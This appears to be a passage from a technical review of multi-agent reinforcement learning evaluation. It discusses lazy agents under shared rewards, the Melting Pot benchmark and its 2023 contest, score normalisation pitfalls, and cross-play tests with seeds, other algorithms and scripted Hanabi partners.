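The same adaptability can lead to cooperation when both sides keep learning. Across ten seeds, agents that played half their games against random strategies and half against other learners came to cooperate, while agents trained only with another learner ended up defecting. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) instead give an agent both a cooperative and a hostile policy. By switching between them in response to the other player,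 a single agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect.

### Lazy agents

When agents share one reward, each agent's reward curve is the same, so plotting them separately would not show which agents earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another learns to do little.

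In their example, two footballers are rewarded for their team's goals. Suppose the better player scores from 50 percent of shots and the weaker one from 10 percent. If they share the shots equally, the team scores from 30 percent. Each shot by the weaker player lowers the team's expected reward, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. The team's success rate rises to 50 percent, but the weaker player no longer practises and never finds out whether they could have become as good.

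The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to a reward. An agent that stands still while a teammate scores out of sight is rewarded for standing still. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious. With more agents, a smaller share of the team's rewards depends on any one agent's actions.

Their remedy is to learn a separate value for each agent and add them up:

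Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂).

Here Q is the team's expected future reward, and each part depends only on one agent's history h and action a. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team reward. In Fetch, a game where two agents collect objects and carry them back, the parts largely separated the rewards each agent produced.

This method did much better than independent learning or a single controller for both agents, but a lazy agent still appeared in a version of Fetch with only one corridor. Agents that shared one network and received a label for their role learned this version perfectly.

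Sharing a network does not always prevent the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system called ReMA in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. In ReMA, one language model acts as both a planner, which breaks a mathematics problem into steps, and a reasoner, which carries them out. The reward depends only on the final answer. After training, the reasoner often returned blank messages or copied the planner.

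To measure each role's influence, Zhang and colleagues hid one message from the model and recorded how much this changed the probabilities of its next output. The reasoner's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell towards zero as the planner took over. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven sets of problems still rose, from 50.2 percent before training to 52.0 percent after. The same model scored 55.1 percent when trained to work alone, a gap that the team's rising score didn't reveal.

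Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divides each turn's learning signal by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much. Conversations with a lazy reasoner tend to be shorter, so training favours them. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The full remedy also rewards influential messages and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and restart. It raised the average to 58.4 percent. The failure did eventually show in the ordinary reward curve, when ReMA's training reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

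*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, lists free-riding under shared rewards as a recurring failure in such systems. It also describes coordinators that start useless sub-agents to collect a bonus for working in parallel.

Shared rewards do not always erase differences between agents. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares shared rewards with rewards for each agent's own damage in a StarCraft II combat game. A classifier could identify a unit's type from the network's internal activity about equally well under both. Teams with individual rewards won 48 percent of games and teams with shared rewards won 39 percent, but this difference could be due to chance, since each method had only three seeds and the standard deviation with individual rewards was 18 points. In a larger game with 48 agents, the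 selected team from each method won 84.4 percent of its test games, but the team with individual rewards earned 73.8 percent of the scripted agents' return, while the team with shared rewards earned 58.4 percent.

### A shared key

Combining individual and collective rewards in one curve can hide a loss of cooperation. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards put two agents in a small grid with a door for each and only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent must drop the key after using it. The other agent cannot tell whether anybody left the key for it, and the first agent benefits from dropping the key only if the other has learned to find and use it.

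Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including value decomposition, with ten seeds each. All nine algorithms opened both doors less often than random agents. Three still earned more total reward than random agents because they had learned to open their own doors. Making the policies more random slightly increased joint success but lowered total reward, so choosing by total reward would favour the less cooperative agents.

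When the agents could also see their own last action, a basic policy-gradient algorithm learned to open both doors much more often than random agents did, though its results varied widely. The other algorithms in this test still failed. The basic algorithm's improvement suggests that it had struggled partly because the agents had no record of dropping the key. The experiment concerns learning with a familiar partner, so it does not show how the agents would do with a stranger.

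### Two roles

An agent that does only one job isn't necessarily lazy. Suppose a task requires one agent to hold a gate open while another carries a box through it. The team earns 1 if the agents do different jobs and 0 if they do the same one. Training produces agent A, which always holds the gate, and agent B, which always carries the box.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

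The trained pair earns 1, while two copies of either agent earn 0. If an experimenter fills each place by choosing A or B at random, the two places get different agents half the time, so the average return is 0.5. With n agents and n essential roles, the chance of filling every role this way is n!/nⁿ, which is 22 percent for three roles and about 4 percent for five.

Ordinary cross-play can miss this dependence. If the first player always starts beside the gate, it may learn to hold the gate in every training run. Pairing first players with second players from other runs then gives a perfect score, even though no agent can do both jobs. Leibo and colleagues use a universalization test to expose such dependence on specialised teammates.

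One reply is that specialisation is efficient, and harmless if the team stays together. Checkers, another game from Sunehag and colleagues, supports the claim that it is efficient. The team gains 10 points when the first agent collects an apple and loses 10 when it collects a lemon. For the second agent, the gain and loss are 1 point each. Lemons block the way to the apples. The team earns 9 points if the second agent collects a lemon and the first then collects an apple, but none if the first agent does both.

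The second part holds if the same agents keep the same roles, none of them fails, and the task still needs those roles in the same proportions. A factory that always installs A and B together may have no reason to teach both jobs to both robots. But if it replaces a broken A with a spare copy of B, output falls to zero. Keeping a team of unconditional cooperators together also does not protect it from a defector who can enter the game. And even in an intact team, a lazy agent wastes resources if it could have done useful work.

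### Curves that would reveal the problem

Individual returns can show who is earning the reward. If the agents share a reward, the experimenter must record which agent triggered each part of it. An inequality measure then summarises the differences. A common choice is Jain's index, which for n agents with returns G₁ to Gₙ is

(the sum of all Gᵢ)² / (n × the sum of all Gᵢ²).

It equals 1 if all returns are equal and 1/n if one agent earns everything. It is designed for returns that are not negative.

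But a low individual return doesn't prove that an agent is idle. To measure an agent's contribution, the experimenter can replace it with one that does nothing and record how much the team's return falls. The table compares two agents that share the work, a pair with one idle agent, and the pair from Checkers.

| Pair | Team return | Individual returns | Jain's index | Loss if agent 2 does nothing |
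|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10 | 5 and 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 2 is idle | 10 | 10 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 clears a lemon | 9 | 10 and −1 | not suitable | 9 |

The agent that clears the lemon has the lowest individual return in the table but makes the largest contribution. Contributions can also mislead, because if either of two agents could do the whole job alone, removing one has no effect, but removing both leaves the job undone. The choice of replacement matters too. Replacing an agent with one that does nothing tests whether the team needs someone in that role, while replacing it with one from another training run tests whether the team needs this particular teammate. For language models, the influence that Zhang and colleagues measured is only a rough proxy for contribution, because a misleading message can also change what comes next.

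None of these curves reveals exploitable cooperators if all the agents cooperate during the measurement. Savcı's yielding team, for example, had nearly equal returns until a defector joined. To detect exploitable cooperators, the experimenter has to replace one agent with a defector at regular intervals during training, without letting the others learn from those games, and plot the remaining agents' returns separately from the defector's. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, that curve would be at 0 for the unconditional cooperator and 9 for tit-for-tat, while the training curve was at 30 for both.

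## Melting Pot: testing agents with populations they never trained with

Melting Pot is a suite of small video games that DeepMind released in 2021. Researchers train a group of agents together, then test members of the group alongside agents they never trained with. These unfamiliar agents come in dozens of kinds, whereas putting a defector into a trained team tests the team with only one.

### How a test works

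Leibo and colleagues call the game world a substrate. It includes the map, objects and rules, but not the players. The focal population consists of the agents under test, and the background population consists of agents they did not train with, which the paper calls bots. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

Researchers may train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but they may use the scenarios only for testing. The focal agents do not learn during a test. They have already trained with the same map and rules, so only the other players are new.

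Suppose a substrate M has N seats. Let cᵢ be 1 if a focal agent takes seat i and 0 if a bot does, and let m be the number of focal seats. The score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × the sum over all seats of cᵢ E[Rᵢ].

Here Rᵢ is the return of the player in seat i. E is the average over policies drawn at random from the focal population f for the focal seats and from the background population g for the other seats. Multiplying by cᵢ excludes the bots' returns from the score.

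The program draws a policy for each seat independently, so one agent can fill several seats while another fills none. In Clean Up, a seven-player game, apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning. If one of seven trained agents does all the cleaning, the probability that it is absent from a scenario with four focal seats is (6/7)⁴, or about 54 percent. Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalise populations that depend on a fixed division of labour.

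In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots. One Clean Up scenario places four focal agents with three bots that only eat apples, and tests whether the group can still keep the river clean.

In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal agents. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant berries in three colours, and berries of each colour ripen faster the more of that colour there is. Four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The focal agents do best by planting green too, because planting red slows the harvest for everybody.

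In universalization mode, the program draws one focal policy and puts a copy in every seat, with no bots, to test what happens if everyone behaves the same way. In Clean Up, the river fills with pollution if the copied policy only eats, and no one eats if it only cleans. Researchers could include this test in training, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures rather than to test generalisation. If a method already trains a single policy in every seat, its universalization score is the same as its training score.

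Some scenarios divide the seats equally between focal agents and bots.

### Making the strangers

A scenario's designer chooses a behaviour, such as planting green berries, and rewards a bot for it during training. The substrate records events such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam, so the designer can reward those events directly. This makes learning easier for the bot than for a focal agent, which has to learn from the screen and the game's own rewards.

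When a behaviour is too complicated for one reward, the designer trains a network to pursue several simple goals and writes a short script that switches between them. For example, one Clean Up bot made this way cleans only while other players are cleaning.

Designers can also build bots for skills that current agents lack. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players must trust each other to guard one entrance each and leave enough apples for more to grow. Existing agents rarely learned this, so the designers penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each bot then guarded and harvested only its own side, which made it a good partner for an agent capable of trust.

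Bots also have to cope with unfamiliar players, or a low score might reflect the bots' failure instead of the focal agents'. Designers therefore train the bots alongside some agents likely to resemble future focal agents. Each candidate bot then plays 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, and the designers reject it if it doesn't behave as intended. This check cannot cover every focal agent the bot will later play with.

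### The 2021 benchmark

The first release had 21 substrates, for two to sixteen players, and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer method that did well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They rewarded one version of each for its own returns and, in games that were not zero-sum, another version for the group's average. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

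The clearest change between training and testing came in Commons Harvest: Open, where sixteen players pick apples from patches that stop regrowing if players strip them bare. The bots in its scenarios take apples without restraint and often use a beam to temporarily remove other players from the game. The table gives returns per focal agent.

| Algorithm and reward | Training | With 2 bots | With 6 bots |
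|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, collective | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, own | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, collective | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, own | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, collective | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

In training, collective-reward agents earned three to four times as much as own-reward agents. Replacing two of the sixteen players with bots cut the collective-reward agents' returns by about two-thirds, and with six bots they earned less than own-reward agents did. The own-reward agents' returns were poor throughout and barely changed. Agents that acted at random earned 30.0 in the training game, presumably because they ate too slowly to exhaust the patches.

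Stag Hunt has a similar tension. Eight players collect tokens for stag or hare and then meet in pairs. Two stag players earn 4 each, a stag player who meets a hare player earns nothing, and a hare player always earns 2. In the two tests below, one focal agent joins seven bots that all favour the same choice.

| Algorithm and reward | Training | With stag bots | With hare bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 |
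| A3C, collective | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| OPRE, own | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| OPRE, collective | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Leibo and colleagues describe the two versions' training scores as similar, although collective-reward OPRE led by 12 points. They attribute collective-reward OPRE's low test scores to training only with cooperators, which let defectors exploit the agents. This could explain the scores in the last column, where the agents probably kept choosing stag. But it doesn't explain why collective-reward agents also did worse with the stag bots, which cooperate.

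The rules suggest another reason. When two players earn the same amount, the one who started the encounter stays and the other leaves the game for 200 steps. Agents that share rewards have no reason to care which of them leaves, so they may never have learned to start the encounter first. This can hurt a lone visitor among strangers, because it earns nothing while it is out.

In Bach or Stravinsky, players earn a reward only if they choose the same composer, but they prefer different ones. A3C and OPRE agents, each trained in an own-reward and a collective-reward version, scored between 10.2 and 10.8 in training. With bots that always chose Bach, the own-reward versions scored 8.3 and 8.9 and the collective-reward versions 1.9 and 1.6. With bots that always chose Stravinsky, all four scored between 0.9 and 1.7. The own-reward agents may have settled on Bach in training. The benchmark trained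 each version only once per game, so another run might have settled on Stravinsky and reversed these results.

In Clean Up, the own-reward agents earned nothing in training, while the collective-reward versions of A3C, OPRE and V-MPO earned 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only the collective-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random. But the collective-reward V-MPO agents' score fell from 188.6 to 28.4 when four of them played with three bots that only ate apples, and to 13.5 in the universalization test.

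A training score of zero could also be misleading. Three own-reward OPRE agents earned 330.6 each when they joined four bots that cleaned the river, compared with 290.7 for the collective-reward version. The own-reward agents could collect plenty of apples once the bots did the cleaning.

The largest collapse under universalization was in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules to keep two linked cycles of reactions running. Own-reward OPRE earned 237.9 in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, but only 1.5 when one policy filled every seat. Leibo and colleagues discuss only OPRE, but own-reward A3C also fell from 82.3 to 0.5 and V-MPO from 185.6 to 6.9. The agents had apparently learned specialised roles. The scenarios with bots did not expose this, probably because other players filled the missing roles.

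Not every chemistry game had this effect. In Branched Chain Reaction, own-reward V-MPO earned 177.6 in training and still earned 138.0 in universalization.

### Why a score of 1 may not be good

Returns vary from less than 1 in some games to several hundred in others, so the benchmark puts them on a common scale before averaging. It uses two kinds of reference agent. One chooses actions at random. The other, called an exploiter, trains directly on one test scenario to maximise its own return. If R is an agent's return in a scenario, its score is

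(R − lowest return)/(highest return − lowest return),

where the lowest and highest returns come from all the agents in the comparison. The random agent was supposed to score about 0 and the exploiter about 1, but they often didn't.

In King of the Hill, two teams fight for control of the centre of the map. Against one team of bots, the exploiter scored −991.1, about the same as a random agent. V-MPO agents, which had never met this team, scored 627.8. An exploiter faces strong opponents from the start and may lose too often to learn anything, whereas agents in self-play face opponents that improve with them. Exploiters also fail when success requires cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, the exploiters earned nothing because each sought only its own reward.

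*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a larger second release, lists 16 scenarios where the exploiter did no better than random. Five were in a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors. An exploiter trained with OPRE instead did well in that game, so the first exploiter's failure there did not mean that the bots were unbeatable.

Scores also depend on which agents are compared. In one scenario of Commons Harvest: Closed, where players can defend rooms full of apples, own-reward V-MPO had a return of 81.2 and own-reward A3C had a return of 44.0. The lowest return was 0, so A3C scored 44.0/81.2, or 0.54. Without V-MPO in the comparison, A3C would have had the highest return and scored 1 without playing any differently.

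A very poor reference agent raises every other agent's normalized score. In Coins, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent's large negative return made all the algorithms look successful, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent earns −200 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns 0 gets a normalized score of 0.95.

Strong bots can have a similar effect. In the 2021 Collaborative Cooking games, no agent earned anything in training. But when one focal agent joined three competent bots in the version with an impassable counter, a random agent earned 198.6, own-reward V-MPO earned 125.0, and the exploiter earned 268.9, so the random agent's score was 0.51. Agapiou and colleagues found a similar result in the second release and explained that the random agent stayed out of the bots' way while the trained agents interfered.

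### Melting Pot 2.0

The second release has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Players can now have different roles. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each substrate. They saved copies of the agents throughout training and tested them in the scenarios, so they could plot returns with unfamiliar players beside the training curve. Such a plot can show when test performance stops improving or starts to fall.

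In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In 2022, a modified A3C came first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think A3C improved mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. A ranking of algorithms can therefore depend on a technical detail that has little to do with social behaviour.

Collective-reward agents still had lower scores overall, but they were now among the best in Stag Hunt, where all three had done badly in the 2021 tests. The algorithms, scenarios and number of runs had all changed, so the reason is unclear. The 2021 Stag Hunt result shows that a good training score can hide a failure, but it doesn't show that collective rewards usually cause one in that game.

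In Collaborative Cooking, rock-paper-scissors and Capture the Flag, all the algorithms scored close to random. In most other games they did better than random but left considerable room for improvement.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with more than 600 participants. Each team submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, where nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards for the walls they claim.

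Teams first developed their agents using 22 public scenarios. The organisers held out another 51, and for ten days teams could submit agents to 12 of these, see their scores and make changes. Each team then chose up to three submissions, and the organisers ranked the teams by their best-scoring submission across all 51. A score above 1 meant the entry had beaten the best algorithm from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

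Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1. The winning team wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching where they failed, without using any learning.

In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents attacked bots and left one another alone. They began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls, so a neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a bot. Later, each agent fired the beam once whenever it first saw another player. There were only eight other players, so any player seen firing more than eight times was also a bot.

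In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others picked apples, and the cleaners had rules for changing jobs later. The agent for each seat was drawn independently, which was meant to prevent a fixed division of labour, but these agents could divide the work again in every episode. Their signals were a convention shared only within the focal population, which was an advantage in this contest.

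Some teams that used reinforcement learning found that their agents' training experience was too narrow. In Allelopathic Harvest, one team rewarded its agents for planting red berries and attacking anyone who planted another colour. Once all the agents planted red, they had nobody to attack and forgot how to do it. The team therefore replaced most of the training players with random agents. Another team improved its agents' behaviour in Clean Up by adding a selfish player during training. A third trained with bots from the public scenarios but found no significant benefit.

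Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm on the final scenarios, so their methods worked beyond the public ones. But Trivedi and colleagues do not compare each team's public and held-out scores, so the size of any drop is unknown. They also suspect that the two sets were more alike than intended. The 12 scenarios that teams could try in advance made up almost a quarter of the final test.

The average score concealed large differences between games. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues also tried to predict how eight of the entries would score in individual scenarios. Using each entry's overall average as the prediction gave a mean squared error of about 0.055. A statistical model that also knew the game and four features of the scenario, such as whether the focal agents were visitors, reduced the error to about 0.013. (These are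 averages of the errors listed for each entry. The paper's own average for the first method, 0.042, does not match its list.)

### Harm to the other players

The contest ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns, so entries could win by harming the bots. In one game of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory peacefully. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. Some test scenarios reward this behavior. In a prisoner's dilemma scenario from 2021, the focal visitor earns most by defecting against seven unconditional cooperators. A3C agents trained on their own reward earned 30.9 there, compared with 5.7 for those trained on the collective reward.

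Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring the average return of the bots as well, since harm to them might indicate how the agents would affect people. They also measured how evenly the bots shared their rewards. For m bots with returns r₁ to rₘ, counting negative returns as zero, the measure is

1 − (the sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j)/(2m × the sum of all rᵢ).

It equals 1 if every bot earns the same. Leibo and colleagues say it is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but the formula gives 1/m for m bots, or 0.25 for four.

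On average, bots earned more with collective-reward agents than with own-reward agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the collective-reward agents had not learned to do the task well. In Chicken, where two aggressive players hurt each other, the bots earned much more with collective-reward agents, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because only some bots found a cooperative partner.

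Leibo and colleagues left zero-sum games out of both measures because the focal agents can gain in those games only at the bots' expense. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended ranking entries separately in each game and using several measures of welfare.

### Results since the contest

*Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the contest results to build profiles of the teams' abilities rather than using a single average. It divides the test episodes into groups of five and finds no trend in scores from one episode to the next, so score drift during testing does not explain the differences between teams.

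Researchers have also kept developing training methods for the held-out scenarios. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) tests its method on five tasks that cover cooperation, competition and social dilemmas. It compares the method with others, including an earlier one from *RPM* (2022), which trained agents for 200 million frames with three seeds. Melting Pot sets no limit on training, so differences in results between papers may reflect the amount of training as well as the method.

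Other studies use Melting Pot's games but not its test scenarios, which pair agents with unfamiliar partners, so a result "on Melting Pot" may be only a training score. *CoDreamer* (2024) explicitly leaves out these scenarios because it studies cooperation and communication among agents that train together. Its agents did significantly better than those trained with a standard method, but this doesn't show how they would do with partners they hadn't trained with.

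*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports learning curves and final returns for three Melting Pot games, over five seeds. One version of its method scores 100 percent in all three games, and COMA, an older method, scores 0. If these percentages are scaled between the worst and best of the seven methods in the table, 100 percent means only that no other method did better. The table has no separate score for play with held-out bots.

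Two more papers use the games for different purposes. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) has seven small language models play Clean Up for 150 steps and Commons Harvest for 400. The original episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so its returns can't be compared with those from 2021. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) measures whether agents given different personalities behave differently enough to tell apart, which is unrelated to how much they earn with strangers.

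Researchers have also used held-out scenarios to test language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 successor contest in which teams received feedback on one set of scenarios before the organisers tested their agents on another.

### Do the bots resemble anyone else?

A Melting Pot score measures performance with co-players that the suite's designers chose. Many of these bots follow one simple rule, such as eating apples without ever cleaning, or cooperating until a partner defects and then always defecting. Their simplicity makes failures easy to interpret, but people and commercial systems are less consistent.

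The bots in the 2021 release were also trained with reinforcement learning, many of them with A3C, one of the algorithms under test. Leibo and colleagues want agents that can deal with unfamiliar people as well as unfamiliar programs. But their benchmark includes no human players, so it does not show whether agents with higher scores would do better with people.

Failing a scenario is more informative than passing one. The apple pickers that lost two-thirds of their return to two greedy bots have a weakness that could also hurt them with other greedy players. An agent that does well in every scenario may still fail with a kind of player the designers didn't think of.

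The designers' choices also affect which agent looks best. In Commons Harvest: Open, collective-reward V-MPO earned 8.3 more than own-reward V-MPO with two bots, but 2.5 less with six. If a deployed agent faced the six-bot situation with probability w and the two-bot situation otherwise, the collective-reward version would earn more on average whenever

8.3(1 − w) > 2.5w,

or when w is below about 77 percent. Giving the two scenarios equal weight favours the collective-reward version, but this weight is a choice by the evaluator and says nothing about how common each situation is.

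The test can also lose its value through repeated use, because anyone can download the original suite's bots and train agents on them. This can raise the agents' scores without making them better with other unfamiliar players. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter trained directly on the test bots earned 55.7 with unconditional cooperators, while the best ordinary agent earned 30.9.

Training directly on the bots is easy to forbid, but choosing an algorithm, a setting or a saved copy by its test score has a similar but weaker effect. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune their algorithms on the final test scores, but they did tune them partly by how well the algorithms learned as exploiters. This gave the test scenarios some influence over the settings.

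Hiding the bots only partly solves the problem. The contest winner's signals worked without any knowledge of the held-out bots, because they relied only on bots not knowing the signals. The organisers also planned to publish the 51 held-out scenarios, which would let later researchers tune their agents to those too. A new set of bots would restore the test only if researchers kept it out of development and used it once, after they had stopped changing their agents.

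## Tests with independently trained, scripted and human partners

In two-player cooperative games, researchers can run a simpler test than Melting Pot by replacing the agent's training partner. The new partner may come from another seed, another version of the program or another algorithm, or it may be a scripted agent, a model of human play or a person. This list runs roughly from most to least similar to the training partner. A good score with one kind of partner is evidence that the agent will play well with others of that kind, but it may not predict scores with other kinds.

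### Another seed

Cross-play between seeds takes little work, because the experimenter only has to rerun the same program. Hu and colleagues used it in the Other-Play experiments as an easy proxy for coordination with people. A high score shows only that a training method produces compatible agents when nothing but the seed changes. That is enough for a company that retrains its robots with the same program and never pairs them with anyone else's.

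Cross-play scores also cluster in games other than Yokai. In a game of hints and guesses, *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports that agents from the same cluster scored almost as well together as they did in self-play, while agents from different clusters scored close to nothing. Suppose one run in ten falls in a small cluster and the rest fall in a large one. An experimenter with four seeds has a 66 percent chance of seeing only the large cluster and missing the gap between clusters. The chance falls to 43 percent with eight seeds and 12 percent with twenty.

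Pairings that share a seed are not independent, and a simple model gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose that runs i and j score

μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

together, where μ is the true average, aᵢ is the general strength of run i as a partner, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Let A be the variance of the general strengths and E the variance of the peculiarities. With S runs, the average over all pairs has variance

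4A/S + 2E/(S(S − 1)).

An experimenter who treats the pairs as independent will instead calculate the variance as (4A + 2E)/(S(S − 1)). If the runs differ only in general strength, E is zero and this variance is too small by a factor of S − 1. With eight seeds, the error bar should then be √7, or about 2.6, times as long.

Using each seed in only one pair, as Forkel and colleagues recommend, gives a variance of 4A/S + 2E/S and a valid error bar. When E is zero, the four pairs from eight seeds are as informative as all 28 possible pairs. When the score depends mostly on the particular pair, as it does with incompatible conventions, this method discards useful information from the other 24 pairs.

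Hu and colleagues also reported cross-play scores after removing the worst agent from each group. With twelve agents, this drops 22 of the 132 off-diagonal entries and shows whether one failed run caused a low average. But someone who trains a single agent might get a failed run, so the adjusted score is useful only alongside the original.

### Another implementation

Researchers have usually tested zero-shot coordination by running one program with several seeds, although it is meant for designers who would each write their own program. Wolski and colleagues used Other-Play in Yokai to examine whether testing across seeds is an adequate substitute for testing across separately written programs.

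Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of the program and trained eight seeds of each, or 176 policies in total. The versions differed in details that a description of the method might leave open, such as the network's type and size, the starting weights, the discount on future rewards, and whether the learning rate fell during training. They kept the 11 versions that averaged at least 5 points in self-play, then paired agents within and across versions.

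| Partner | Average score | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, different seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different version | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04 points, and Wolski and colleagues conclude that testing across seeds is a reasonable proxy for testing across implementations. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the difference is zero. If the two errors are independent, the intervals imply a difference between −0.25 and 0.33, so changing the implementation could lower the score by up to about 7 percent. The range may be somewhat wider, because each seed plays with agents from all ten other versions and those scores are not fully independent.

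Excluding weak versions was sensible, because a developer would notice a low self-play score before releasing an agent. But the exclusion removed every version whose network had no memory of earlier turns. The result therefore applies to implementations that already work well in self-play.

The versions also came from one team that changed settings in one program. Separate teams might choose different learning algorithms, or misread the description of the method in ways the team did not simulate. Wolski and colleagues tested one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the result holds for others, such as Off-Belief Learning. Designers who use Other-Play in Yokai and get good self-play scores can reasonably expect that ordinary coding choices will not spoil coordination.

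### Another algorithm

Designers who have never heard of each other will not agree on a training method. Inter-algorithm cross-play covers this case by pairing agents that different algorithms produced. Wolski and colleagues trace the idea to Lucas and Allen, who proposed it in 2022 together with Any-Play, a training method designed to do well on it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* defines the score as the average of

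½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where one algorithm trained the pair A₁ and A₂, and another trained the pair B₁ and B₂. Each algorithm's agents play in both seats, so an advantage in one seat does not distort the result.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) applies this test to several methods, with only three seeds for each. Other-Play agents scored lower with other Other-Play seeds than in self-play, but cooperated surprisingly well with agents trained by R2D2, the algorithm they were based on. The paper's own method, R3D2, was competitive with the others in self-play and across its own seeds, but its main advantage was with partners trained by Off-Belief Learning. Scores within each method would not have shown either result.

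A good inter-algorithm score is evidence that an agent will work well with agents from similar research programs, but the score depends on which algorithms the experimenter includes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that some agents may have trained with partners very like the ones in the test. For example, Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with saved self-play agents, so testing it with more self-play agents gives it an advantage. Removing each method's familiar partners would not fully solve the problem, because the methods would then face different tests.

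### Scripted partners in Hanabi

Passing the seed test does not guarantee success with simple scripted partners. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five agents in self-play with Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents averaged 18.55 points with themselves and 18.80 with one another, so they passed the seed test.

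Canaan and colleagues then paired them with seven rule-based agents, playing 1,000 games per pairing. Five of these agents follow sensible strategies that people might use. IGGI, Internal and Outer play a card only when they know it is safe, while VDB and Piers also play cards that are at least 60 percent likely to be playable. Of the other two, LegalRandom picks legal moves at random, and Flawed gives random hints and takes reckless risks.

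The five Rainbow agents averaged between 3.69 and 4.67 points with the seven partners. LegalRandom and Flawed lower these figures because almost every team that includes either one loses all its lives and scores zero. Without those two, the averages are still only 5.2 to 6.5.

The scripted partners' rules help to explain the failures. Rainbow agents did best with VDB and Piers, scoring about 8 points with each. Canaan and colleagues suggest that the Rainbow agents tend to hint at playable cards, which helps a partner that acts on incomplete information. IGGI needs more information before it plays, and the Rainbow agents averaged only 4.2 points with it. They could not recognise IGGI's style and adjust because their network received no game history beyond the last action.

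An agent that does well with a scripted partner may do poorly with partners that follow different rules, even a copy of itself. Canaan and colleagues trained another agent with all seven scripted partners, and it averaged 10.38 points with them but only 5.62 with a copy of itself. An agent trained only with IGGI scored 11.01 with IGGI and 0.37 with a copy of itself. IGGI never acts on uncertain information, so a misleading hint does no harm in training. A copy of the trained agent has learned to treat hints as a signal to play, so it may act on the same hint and lose a life.

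### Tests of single situations

Scores from complete games can hide failures in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adapting unit tests, which programmers use to check that a program gives the right output in specific cases. Each test puts an Overcooked agent in a chosen situation and checks whether it responds correctly within a time limit.

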